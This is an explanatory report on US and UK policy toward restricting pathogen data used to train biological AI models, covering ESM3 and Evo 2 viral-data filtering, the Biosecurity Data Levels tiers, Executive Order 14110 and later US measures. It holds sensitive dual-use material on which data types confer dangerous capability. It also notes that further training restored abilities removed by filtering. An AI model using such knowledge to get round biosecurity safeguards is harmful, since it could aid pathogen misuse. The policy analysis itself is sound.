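# Government positions on restricting biological data to limit AI-enabled bioweapon risk

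## Why governments are asked to restrict biological data

Biological data are information collected from living systems, such as gene sequences or test results. Anyone can download much of it from public databases. Some biosecurity researchers want governments to limit access to the small part that concerns dangerous pathogens, because an AI model trained on it might help someone design a more dangerous pathogen. The US government addressed the question in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, and the UK government has since done so too.

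### What a model learns from the data

Biological AI models are trained mainly on biological data rather than text, but many learn in much the same way as chatbots. The developer hides part of a DNA or protein sequence, the model predicts the missing part, and training adjusts the model to reduce its errors. With enough training, the model learns which sequences evolution tends to keep. Mutations it rates as very unlikely often disrupt a biological function, so the model can assess mutations that no one has labelled for it.

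Models learn patterns in biological sequences from sequence data, and the shapes that proteins fold into from structure data. Functional data link a sequence to what it does, such as how easily a virus spreads. They usually come from laboratory experiments and are scarcer than sequence or structure data. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) identifies functional data, rather than sequences or static structures, as a current barrier to more capable models.

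Researchers worry most about functional data on pathogens because it is hard to predict from a genome alone how transmissible or virulent a virus will be. These traits depend on interactions within cells and bodies, which are complicated and noisy. A model can learn them more directly from a dataset that records which variants spread better or escape immunity. The same dataset is useful for designing vaccines, which makes it dual-use (fit for both beneficial and harmful ends).

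Another reason to look at data as well as models is practical. A chatbot's developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests. Biological models cannot detect a user's intent or refuse a request, so safeguards have to come mostly from outside the model, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out. Many developers also release their models openly, which leaves them little control over how people use them.

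### What happened when developers left viral data out

The best evidence that data shape capability comes from two developers who removed viral data from their own models as a precaution.

The cleaner comparison concerns ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale. Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2025) describe it in the supplement to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*. They removed 10.6 million sequences from the open version's training data that matched viral proteins or proteins from the US government's list of select agents and toxins. They also trained an unfiltered version with the same computing power. They tested both models' predictions of the effects of single mutations against laboratory measurements in 217 datasets, 28 of them on viral proteins. The score is a rank correlation, where 1 means that the model puts the mutations in the same order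 as the experiment and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

| Test | Without filtering | With filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation effects, viral proteins (rank correlation) | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Mutation effects, other proteins (rank correlation) | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Predicted shape of viral proteins (accuracy, maximum 1) | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The filter did roughly what its designers wanted. The filtered model's viral score of 0.17 was no better than that of a crude baseline with no information about the protein family, and the model lost almost nothing elsewhere. However, the loss on protein shape was small, and the filter weakened an ability that was already modest, since an older statistical method beat the unfiltered version on the viral datasets.

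Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute and its partners, is the other case. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, trained it on 9.3 trillion DNA base pairs but excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms, including humans, whose cells have a nucleus. They found no correlation between the model's ratings of proteins from human viruses and the proteins' measured fitness. When they prompted it with part of such a protein, it completed the rest about as well as chance. They don't report results for an otherwise identical model trained with the viral data, so the size of the effect is harder to estimate than for ESM3.

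Neither result provides much evidence about real-world harm. The tests were done entirely on computers, and predicting mutations more accurately is far from producing a working pathogen, let alone carrying out an attack. Because both teams mainly removed sequences, their results also bear only indirectly on the belief that functional data are the most dangerous kind.

Further training can also undo the exclusions. Brixi and colleagues caution that training for a specific task may bypass theirs. Some of the researchers who now propose data controls trained Evo 2 further on viral sequences, which restored part of the missing ability. This supports the claim that data matter. It also means that one developer's restraint achieves little while the data stay open to everyone else, which is the main argument for asking governments to restrict the data.

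### The Biosecurity Data Levels proposal

In 2025 scientists marked the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where geneticists worked out safety principles for recombinant DNA. Afterwards more than 100 researchers endorsed a statement that opposed using AI for "deliberately harmful applications such as bioweapons development" and called for a system of data access control. About a dozen academics and policy researchers then turned that call into a non-binding, tiered scheme, published in *Science* as *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026). Press reports confused the statement with the scheme. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), for example, wrongly said that the 100 researchers had endorsed the scheme.

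*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL) by what an AI model could be expected to learn from them. The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Access condition |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, the vast majority of biological data | None; monitoring optional |
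| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses from families that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which hosts they infect | Accreditation of the user's identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses from families likely to infect humans, such as transmissibility, virulence and immune evasion | Approval of the particular use |
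| BDL-4 | Changes that make viruses from families with human pandemic potential worse than known natural strains | Screening of the user in advance |

Each level keeps the safeguards of the one below and adds more. At BDL-3 and BDL-4, the data would sit in a trusted research environment, a secure computing system where approved scientists run their code on the data and take away only results that have passed a check. Health researchers already handle patient records this way, for example in England's OpenSAFELY. If someone trains a model on the most hazardous data inside such a system, the operator should also stop the raw model from leaving.

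The rules would apply only to newly created data. Congress would set up an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write them. Before collecting data, scientists would classify it using a simple tool from the Board. Institutional or regional committees would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, the Board would review the more worrying cases itself, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. Unlike most earlier US research oversight, the rules would bind private laboratories as well as government grantees. Under the proposal, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, would start with its own rules if Congress is slow.

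### Objections and replies

Much of the relevant data is already public, so the scheme covers only new data. Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity specialist who signed the Asilomar statement, argues in an essay for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, that pulling existing data off the internet would probably be futile and could hurt the public health systems that depend on it. But she also argues that most of the data needed to train future models does not exist yet.

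That answer works only if future models need the new data. According to *Responsible AI in biotechnology* (2025), some experts doubt this because design methods often draw on unrelated or widely available data. Bloomfield and colleagues note that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the tiers would need revision if models can generalise well enough from sequences. They describe the scheme as a set of hypotheses to test. The ESM3 and Evo 2 results do not settle the question, and a proper test would add and remove functional datasets one at a time.

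Another objection is that restrictions would hinder open science. Governments want more data for AI. The White House's Genesis Mission, for example, aims to train AI on very large scientific datasets. The paper argues that BDL-0 leaves nearly all data open, and that narrow, objective rules with deadlines and appeals would spare scientists the delays they know from other regimes. It adds that controlling the data needed to retrain a model for harm would make it less risky to release the model openly. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, a co-author, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access but that nobody should post such data "where no one can track who downloads it".

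Still, the safeguards suggested for the top levels, BDL-3 and BDL-4, would be a real burden. They include facial recognition and software that tracks each user for months to learn how they type. The authors admit that one of the listed techniques, which keeps data hidden even while a computer works on them, may be impossible to sustain in research. They want Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply.

 

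Access rules could also slow the response to an outbreak, when open data matter most. The World Health Organization regards the sharing of pathogen genomes as crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics, and the proposal would let expert panels lift restrictions on the relevant data during an outbreak. This exception would be hard to run. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a broadly sympathetic post from the University of Virginia, considers how it would have worked in early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the virus on January 10, and vaccine designers were using such data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. A panel would have had to act in those weeks, before anyone knew how large the threat was. The exception would need a fast trigger, which the proposal does not yet specify.

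Other countries may not take part, and openly published data cross borders immediately. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. They expect agreement because no country gains from the spread of these capabilities, and they cite the Human Genome Project as a precedent for shared data rules. Pannu and Bloomfield have also argued that the United States should lead because most of the high-tier data originate there, according to the summary of their Lawfare interview, *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*. US leadership would at least gain time, but this answer is weaker than the others because it depends on diplomacy succeeding.

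### The limits that already exist protect people, not pathogens

Governments already restrict some biological data, mainly human genetic data. NIH requires its grantees to protect individuals' genetic data, and committees of agency employees screen requests for access, a system NIH calls controlled access. These rules are conditions of funding and access, not general law, and their main purpose is privacy. A 2025 NIH notice on generative AI also protects privacy by barring approved users from sharing models they have trained on controlled human genomic data, since a model can leak the records it was trained on. NIH's 2026 draft policy on controlled-access data also concerns data from human participants.

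The US government now restricts biological data to keep it from rival states as well as to protect privacy. Since April 2025, NIH has refused access to its controlled repositories to institutions in "countries of concern", including China, Russia and Iran.

Such controls can slow research. Michelman (2026), in *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research*, describes a neuroscientist who went to download data from a study of adolescent brain development and found that a federal security standard for highly sensitive information now applied to its genomic data. The proposal uses NIH's record as a model, but also warns that access committees can take months and that researchers have little chance of appeal.

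The Justice Department's binding rule on bulk sensitive data, in force since April 2025, prohibits or restricts transactions that would give countries of concern access to large sets of Americans' personal data. It covers human omics data, which is large-scale data on the molecules that make up human cells, but expressly excludes pathogen-specific data embedded in those datasets. A US company may therefore break the law by selling the genomes of 200 Americans to a buyer in China, but the rule does not stop it from publishing measurements of how a virus spreads.

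## Executive Order 14110 and the review of federal data

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It addressed the danger that someone might use pathogen data to help build a weapon, which the existing limits mostly don't address. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies and binds them without a vote in Congress, but it cannot override a statute, and a later president can cancel it. President Trump canceled this one on January 20, 2025, the day he took office.

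Most of the order concerned AI in general. Three provisions dealt directly with biological data, and a related one commissioned a report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats.

| Section | What it required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2(b) | Companies to report large models trained mainly on biological sequences | Applied from early 2024 until the revocation |
| 4.4(a)(i) | The Department of Homeland Security to report on AI and CBRN threats | Delivered by the end of April 2024 |
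| 4.4(a)(ii) | The Defense Department to commission a study of AI, biosecurity and biological data | Published in 2025, after the revocation |
| 4.7(a) | The Chief Data Officer Council to write guidelines for security reviews | Apparently with the White House budget office by December 2024 |
| 4.7(b) | Agencies to review their data for CBRN risks | No announced result |

None of these provisions closed a dataset. The security review in section 4.7 came closest, since it could have led agencies to withhold data they would otherwise publish.

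### How the security review was meant to work

Section 4.7 of *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) aimed "to improve public data access and manage security risks". Access comes first, in keeping with the OPEN Government Data Act, which Congress passed in 2018 and which makes federal data open by default. Agencies must keep an inventory of their data and publish what they lawfully can in machine-readable formats. Biden's order cited that law and directed officials to pursue its goals while they looked for dangerous data.

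In the first of two steps, the Chief Data Officer Council, which brings together the officials who manage data at each agency, had 270 days to write initial guidelines for security reviews, including reviews of data that could aid the development of CBRN weapons or autonomous tools for cyber attacks. The Council had to consult the Departments of Defense, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence. It did not have to consult the Department of Health and Human Services, whose National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs many of the largest biological databases, although the department's data officer sits on the Council.

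Agencies then had 180 days to review all the data in their inventories and address the highest-priority CBRN risks of releasing it, including the risk that someone could train AI systems on it. The order didn't define dangerous data or prescribe a remedy, so an agency could have withdrawn a dataset, moved it to managed access, removed a few columns or decided no change was needed.

The review rested on the argument that a dataset that poses no security risk alone may pose one when combined with other available information. The same problem arises in privacy, where a list of hospital admissions without names can identify patients if it is matched against a public register by birth date and postcode. In biology, an agency might publish the sequences of many variants of a virus, and a university might publish laboratory measurements of how those variants behave. The two datasets become functional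 data only when combined. AI developers routinely merge datasets, so they may create such combinations unintentionally.

The argument is sound, but accepting it makes a review much harder. An official can't judge a dataset by its contents alone and has to know what other agencies, universities and countries have published. Almost any dataset could complete some dangerous combination, and if the rest is already public, the last agency to publish has the whole responsibility for caution. Limiting action to the highest-priority risks sensibly kept the task manageable, though it left the difficult decision about which risks qualified to the guidelines.

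Even a thorough review would have covered only part of the data that worry biosecurity researchers, because agency inventories list data that an agency creates, collects, controls or maintains. They would often exclude measurements that a university makes with a federal grant and keeps on its own servers, and would normally exclude a private company's data.

### What became of the guidelines

The Council's guidelines were due on July 26, 2024, and the agencies had 180 days after the guidelines were ready to complete their reviews. If the Council finished on time, the reviews were due on January 22, 2025. Trump revoked the order on January 20, which ended the duty to review two days before that deadline. If the Council finished late, the agencies' deadline was later by the same number of days.

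It is not clear when that was. On the day of the first deadline, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) reported that agencies had completed every 270-day action on schedule, which would include the guidelines. Five months later, however, the Council's chair, Kirsten Dalboe, wrote in *CDO Council 2024 Review* (2024) that the Council had developed "initial AI Security Guidelines" and submitted them to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies, "for further action". She looked forward to their next steps in 2025.

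Dalboe didn't mention the executive order, but Dalboe's description closely matches section 4.7. Both accounts can be true if the White House counted a draft as a completed action. But if OMB still had to act at the end of December, most agencies probably had no final guidelines to apply, and a government-wide review by January 22 was unlikely even without the revocation.

The CDO Council's authorisation lapsed on December 15, and OMB re-established it in January with the same members and leaders, as the trade publication FedScoop reported. The Council still exists and now lists responsible AI adoption and the expansion of open data among its priorities.

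No published text of the guidelines has been found, and the official summaries don't report any results. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), issued on the order's first anniversary, credited agencies with more than 100 completed actions but mentioned no finished data review or withdrawn dataset. Dalboe's account mentioned neither. An agency may have examined its data without announcing it, but there is no evidence that section 4.7 changed what anyone could download.

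### The open-data rules that remained

Five days before the revocation, OMB's director, Young (2025), issued separate guidance on the 2018 open-data law, *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018*. She used the usual name for the combined-data argument, the "mosaic effect", and told agencies to consider publicly available data "in any medium and from any source" before they release potentially sensitive information. Because the guidance rests on the statute, it stayed in place when Biden's order was revoked.

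The guidance applies the mosaic effect mainly to privacy. Its detailed instructions concern the risk that someone will re-identify people in data from which an agency has removed names. A short paragraph on national security lets agencies withhold data that would endanger it, but does not mention CBRN weapons. An agency that already suspects a pathogen dataset is dangerous therefore has grounds to withhold it, but is no longer under an order to look for such datasets.

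Under the guidance, agencies should also publish eligible data unless the factors against release outweigh the public interest, and "in case of doubt, openness should prevail". When only part of a dataset is unsuitable, agencies should remove as little as possible and consider publishing the rest.

Young described the goal for open government data as access for anyone at any time, without personal identification, and she counted registration requirements among the restrictions that hinder it. That goal is hard to reconcile with managed access, which even the lowest restricted tier of the Biosecurity Data Levels would require. A federal agency that wanted to adopt the tiers would first have to show that the data did not belong in the open category. The law permits this, but the agency would have to make the case for each dataset separately.

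### A lower reporting threshold for biological models

Section 4.2 required private companies to report to the government under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Developers of the most powerful models had to tell the Department of Commerce about their training plans, how they protected the finished models from theft, and the results of safety tests. Until official testing guidance existed, they also had to report any tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use.

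The duty applied to most models only if their training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Biological models are generally much smaller than leading chatbots, so a single threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed them.

Evo 2 is a DNA model whose developers left viruses that infect humans and other eukaryotes out of its training data. Training its largest version is usually estimated to have taken 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations, which is more than 22 times the order's threshold for biological models but only about a forty-fourth of its general threshold. A common rule of thumb multiplies the model's 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers it learns) by the 9.3 trillion base pairs it trained on, and then by six, which gives a similar figure of about 2.2 × 10²⁴.

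Evo 2 was released in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked, so its developers did not have to report the finished model to the government. They may have had to report its training, because the order also covered ongoing and planned training, and a model of that size takes months to train. However, the duty to report models applied only to "companies", while the duty to report large computing clusters also applied to individuals and other organisations. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit, might have argued that it was exempt, but its partner Nvidia, the chip maker, is a company.

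At least one biological model crossed the reporting threshold while the order was in force. The largest version of ESM3, which EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, took more than 10²⁴ operations to train. Outsiders could not easily tell how the reporting system worked in such cases. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, which tracked the order with two partner groups, noted that the Commerce Department had not disclosed which companies had to comply. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make reporting quarterly.

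The threshold was a crude way to find dangerous models because it was based on how much computing a developer used and took no account of the data beyond whether they were mainly biological sequences. Evo 2 was well above it despite the viruses missing from its training data. A small model trained on measurements of how variants of a virus spread could have stayed far below it, because functional datasets are small and need little computing. The provision gave officials early notice of large projects, but it did not require developers to leave out any data, nor did it let Commerce stop a training run.

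### What the government's advisers recommended

The order also asked two groups for advice. One was the Department of Homeland Security, which had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop CBRN threats and how AI might help to counter them. Its assignment was mainly about models. It was asked to identify which types might present CBRN risks and to recommend how to oversee their training, deployment, publication and use. The department sent its report to the president and released selected findings on April 29, 2024. The report was advisory and created no duties for laboratories or database managers.

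The order assigned the question about data to the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, private nonprofit bodies that advise the US government. It asked them to consider the security implications of training generative AI on datasets that the government "hosts, generates, funds the creation of, or otherwise owns", especially pathogen and omics data. This scope was broader than the agencies' inventories because it included data from federal grants, wherever scientists kept them. The National Academies focused on transmissible threats that could cause epidemics or pandemics.

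The study was poorly timed to inform the Chief Data Officer Council's guidelines. Its findings would have been an obvious basis for them, and the Council's chair was among the officials due to receive it, but the order set a deadline only for signing the study contract. According to Stanford HAI, the expert committee scheduled its first closed meeting for June 14, 2024, six weeks before the guidelines were due. The committee's report came out in 2025, when the order was no longer in effect.

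The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) argues against broad restrictions. It says risky data are hard to define because researchers struggle to work out which features of the training data lead a neural network to a given prediction. Nobody can say in advance which data points to remove so that a model fails to predict greater virulence but can still predict that a virus used to deliver a vaccine is harmless. The report considers the main alternative, removing large swaths of data, impractical and more likely to hinder research, since the best models learn from enormous general datasets before developers specialise them.

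It gave an example of how restrictions can delay research. Safeguards on AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, blocked vaccine researchers who wanted to use it for work on mpox, and they got access after several weeks. Those safeguards restricted the use of a model rather than data, but the National Academies also warned that leaving data on harmful agents out of training could weaken models for vaccine design.

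The ESM3 comparison supports only part of this argument. The filter barely affected predictions for non-viral proteins, so excluding a fairly large amount of data need not harm biology in general. The comparison gives the committee's point more support within virology, because the filter could not separate predictions that help an attacker from those that help a vaccine designer. The argument is also weaker against managed access than against exclusion, since approved scientists could still train models on the restricted data.

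The National Academies committee considered managed access and described NIH's All of Us programme, which holds volunteers' health and genetic data in a trusted research environment. Researchers cannot take out individual records or any model they train. The committee doubted that this approach suited biological training data in general, but accepted that an operator could contain the whole process, from data to finished tool, if necessary. It noted in the same chapter that a 2003 NIH policy had let researchers seek exemptions from data sharing on grounds of biosafety or national security.

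The committee wanted more and better data rather than restrictions. It recommended that federal funders create AI-ready biological datasets and make them public, and that agencies treat their biological databases as strategic assets, with reliable records of where the data came from and funding for long-term maintenance. It also recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which the government would watch for new datasets that might make a worrying capability possible and then test whether models had acquired it.

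This preference was consistent with what the committee thought models could do. It judged that AI tools could already help design single molecules such as toxins, but that no tool could design an entirely new virus and the data to train one did not exist. Models that could infer virulence from a genome would also need larger and more robust datasets. The National Academies expected significant bottlenecks in producing a pathogen even from a finished design, because a virus is a complex system and much harder to make than a single protein.

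Advocates of data controls accept much of that assessment, but see it as a reason to set access rules before anyone collects the missing data. The committee's programme of building public datasets could make those data available to everyone unless someone decides which datasets to leave out. Monitoring helps only if officials can act on a warning, and they cannot recall a dataset once it is public.

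Later work has made the finding on viruses partly out of date. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. They started from a small, well-studied virus that cannot infect people, so the result is far from designing a human pathogen from scratch. But it shows that a model can design a working viral genome, which no tool could do when the committee reported. The team first trained the models further on genomes related to the starting virus. This supports the view that a small, specialised dataset can give a model a new ability, although the data were ordinary sequences, not functional data.

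## US policy since 2025: the biotechnology commission and the AI Action Plan

When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, agencies were no longer required to search federal data for CBRN risks, and none of the main policies since then restores that requirement. The government has instead tried to produce more biological data and to keep sensitive data from China. Its measures against bioweapons cover laboratory experiments, orders for synthetic DNA and tests of AI models.

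| Policy | Form | What it covers | Limit on access to pathogen data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology commission's report, April 2025 | Advice to Congress | Proposals for national data infrastructure | Proposes general access controls for a new platform |
| Executive Order 14292, May 2025 | Order to agencies | Risky experiments and purchases of synthetic DNA | None |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Plan | Recommended actions for agencies | None |
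| Genesis Mission order, November 2025 | Order to agencies | An Energy Department platform for AI in science | General security rules for data on the platform |
| AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act, March 2026 | Two bills | Format of data from federally funded research | None |
| High-risk research policy, July 2026 | Funding terms | Experiments that make biological agents more dangerous | None on data as such; bars computational work with entities of concern |
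| Synthesis screening policy, November 2026 | Funding terms | Purchases of synthetic DNA and RNA, and of machines that make them | None |

### The commission's web of data

Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology as an advisory body, and several of its commissioners are members of Congress. The commission published its main report in April 2025. Its recommendations are not binding unless Congress or an agency acts on them.

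In the report's recommendation 4.1, *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, the commissioners argued that the United States makes poor use of its biological data. Agencies, universities and even individual laboratories organise their data differently, so a researcher may need months to answer a single question. The National Center for Biotechnology Information, part of NIH, runs one of the most comprehensive genomic collections in the world, but AI developers need to combine data from its separate databases, which were not designed to be used together.

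The commission wants Congress to authorise the Department of Energy to build a Web of Biological Data, a single point of entry for researchers. One of the department's national laboratories would manage it and spend the first two years testing it with existing datasets. The Web would then start to connect all existing biological data from federally funded sources, and could later add other sources.

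The Web's designers would build in cybersecurity and access controls from the start, with safeguards "proportionate to the sensitivity of the data". For example, the commission said that medical records and human genomic data need different protection from plant genomes produced by basic research. The commission expected the Web's managers to settle many details case by case. Its example is about privacy, but the same principle would let the managers set stricter terms for hazardous pathogen data.

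Those terms would matter more on a common platform than in scattered databases. The commission wants to combine datasets because they are often more valuable together than separately, but Biden's order treated that same property as a security risk. However, checking users and logging downloads is much easier at one access point than at dozens. The Web could make misuse easier or harder, depending on rules that the commission left to others.

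The commission also recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) define AI-ready data. At a minimum, such data would be available in raw form, carry machine-readable descriptions and be accessible to software within a year of collection. Federal funders would eventually require large biological datasets to meet the standard, with case-by-case exemptions. The standard is compatible with managed access because data can be accessible to software without being public, but the one-year deadline would leave little time to debate whether to restrict a difficult dataset.

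Two other proposals would create new data. The Department of the Interior would sequence the genomes of animals, plants, fungi and bacteria on public lands, beginning with five national parks. The National Science Foundation would build a network of "cloud labs", automated laboratories that can produce large amounts of data quickly.

### Why the commission wants to keep data from China

The commission's main security argument is that China has an asymmetric advantage in biological data. Chinese institutions use public data from around the world, including American data, while China collects its own data and closes them to outsiders. The commission wants the government to stop China from acquiring American biological data that are "bulk and sensitive".

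The complaint about reciprocity is reasonable, but it is about competition. Controls meant to deny data to a rival state screen users differently from controls meant to prevent misuse. A test of nationality or affiliation would exclude a vaccine researcher in Shanghai and admit a would-be attacker in Ohio. Checking each user's identity and purpose could serve both aims, so the Web's access controls might still help with biosecurity. The argument also gives little reason to restrict a small dataset on a dangerous virus, which is neither "bulk" nor "sensitive" in the privacy sense.

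The commission did address misuse elsewhere in its report. It supported synthesis screening, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security commentary by Melissa Hopkins, notes that the commission also proposed testbeds for assessing risk. Neither measure limits who can obtain pathogen data, because screening controls physical DNA and testbeds examine finished tools.

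### The bills that followed

Senator Todd Young, who chairs the commission, and Representative Ro Khanna, one of its members, introduced companion bills on March 12, 2026 to carry out part of recommendation 4.1. Young's bill, S. 4069, the U.S. Senate's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* (2026), went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Khanna's bill, H.R. 7907, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* (2026), went to the House Science Committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) still described S. 4069 only as introduced on November 16, and there is no sign that the House bill has gone further. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

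The Senate bill would give NIST two years to define AI-ready data and set standards for datasets from qualifying federally funded research. NIST would also write policies for each funding agency so that grantees meet the standards. Under the House bill, NIST would only "facilitate" the standards and advise agencies that ask for help.

Both bills would have NIST set up a public database where agencies may publish AI-ready datasets, but neither would create the Web of Biological Data. Congress would thus adopt the part of the commission's advice that makes data easier to train on, without the platform meant to control access to that data.

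The Senate bill has no provision on misuse. It calls for cybersecurity frameworks. It also lets NIST's director declare that a dataset is not AI-ready even if it meets the definition, after consulting the responsible agency's chief data officer. The director might use this power to exempt a hazardous dataset from the requirement, but the bill doesn't give danger as a ground for doing so. Agencies could also still choose not to publish their data. The list of agencies that NIST must consult includes Defense, Energy and NIH but omits Homeland Security, which advised on CBRN risks under Biden's order.

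### The AI Action Plan's biosecurity section

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. It is a list of recommended actions for federal agencies and has no binding force on laboratories or companies. In the text, which is available as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration warned that AI could create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesise harmful pathogens. It recommended three responses:

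- Institutions that receive federal research money should have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from providers that screen the sequences and verify their customers, with enforcement instead of voluntary promises.
- Providers should share information that helps them spot fraudulent or malicious customers.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, should work with security agencies to test AI models for national security risks.

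The second measure addresses buyers who evade screening by splitting a dangerous sequence into fragments and ordering them from different companies, so that, as Hopkins explains, no company sees the whole. The "data sharing" in this part of the plan therefore means sharing records about orders and customers, not the data used to train models.

All three measures apply late in the process, when someone has already trained a model or is ready to order DNA. There is a good case for concentrating on synthesis, because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone and checks on orders leave research data open to everybody else. But the approach relies on screening software recognising what a model has designed. NIST has warned that current tools might miss AI-designed sequences of concern, according to the Congressional Research Service.

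Model testing also has gaps. CAISI works with developers through voluntary agreements, and the plan directs it towards frontier systems, most of which are general-purpose language models. Hopkins urged CAISI to test a very small number of biological models too, chosen partly by their training data. But a group that trains a model privately on public data would have no reason to offer it for testing.

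### The plan's data section

The rest of the plan would mostly expand access to data. The administration wants the United States to build "the world's largest and highest quality AI-ready scientific datasets" and presents this as a contest with countries that have collected more data. It told a White House science subcommittee to recommend minimum quality standards for biological and other scientific data used in training. It also proposed favoring grant applicants who have published good datasets.

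Two passages support keeping some data restricted. Federally funded researchers would have to disclose only the "non-proprietary, non-sensitive" datasets that AI models use in their research. The National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy would create secure computing environments where AI developers could work with restricted federal data.

The plan doesn't define "sensitive", so an agency could apply the word to pathogen data. The secure environments would also provide much of the infrastructure that the upper Biosecurity Data Levels require. However, they are for data that agencies already restrict. The surrounding text is about individual rights, privacy and the confidential records of statistical agencies, and the stated goal is to make such data easier to use. No provision in the plan requires agencies to put open pathogen datasets behind access controls or otherwise limits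 pathogen data.

The administration also took up the commission's idea of sequencing life on federal lands, saying it would "explore" such a programme. The programme would cover "all biological domains" and help to train future biological models. It is unclear whether it would include viruses, because scientists usually count three domains of life (bacteria, archaea and eukaryotes), none of which includes viruses.

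Hopkins recommended that the programme consider leaving out potential epidemic or pandemic pathogens, or else secure any dual-use data it produces. She suggested tiers of access, from open data to data limited to verified or accredited users, and cited GISAID, the international database of influenza sequences, as a precedent for checking who uses pathogen data. She also questioned whether the government should pay for a large sequencing effort and then let adversaries train more capable models on the results.

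Her broader proposal would apply to new datasets in general. CAISI would identify biological datasets that could enable a pandemic, and scientists would have to follow its rules on managed access as a condition of receiving federal funding or using government-funded computers. This resembles the Biosecurity Data Levels but would need less from Congress, because agencies can already attach terms to their grants. But it would not cover privately funded laboratories, and it would give CAISI, which mostly tests models, the unfamiliar job of classifying virology data.

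The case for an exception is weaker for the sequencing programme than for automated laboratories, which the plan would also fund. A survey of wild organisms would mainly yield genome sequences, and the researchers who favour data controls worry more about functional data. An automated laboratory can run thousands of experiments and record the result of each. Hopkins gave data on transmissibility and immune evasion as examples of what such laboratories should not produce for bad actors. The administration proposed to fund the laboratories but set no terms for such data.

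### The Genesis Mission

On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to carry out part of this programme. The order launched the Genesis Mission and directs the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines federal supercomputers, scientific datasets and AI models. Biotechnology is one of the priority areas.

The order sets stricter terms for data than the Action Plan does. The department must run the platform to federal standards for classification, supply-chain security and cybersecurity. Before outside collaborators can use its data, models or computers, they must be vetted and authorised, and must comply with rules on classified information, privacy and export control. These requirements are a form of managed access to the platform's datasets.

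Its purpose is to protect national security and American competitiveness in general, and the order does not single out pathogen data or set tiers of biological risk. The department could add such tiers under its general duty to keep the platform secure, but they would protect only the platform's own copies. Anyone the department turns away could still download a dataset that is also in a public repository.

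### Executive Order 14292 and the July 2026 research policy

The administration's strictest biosecurity measures come from a different order, Executive Order 14292 of May 5, 2025. It called for an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. It also directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to replace two sets of rules from 2024, one on risky pathogen research and the other on synthesis screening.

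The first replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which OSTP approved on July 20. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and for certain research in countries of concern or by foreign entities of concern. Earlier oversight relied mainly on lists of agents and types of experiment. The new policy is based on what an experiment could produce and how serious the consequences for society would be, according to the law firm Butler Snow in *New federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research*.

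For AI, the policy's restrictions begin with laboratory work. The policy applies when a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent that would meet the definition, even if the idea came from in silico research. "Purely computational" research "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern", according to the text quoted in Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. That exemption expressly covers building models and using them to design novel biological agents.

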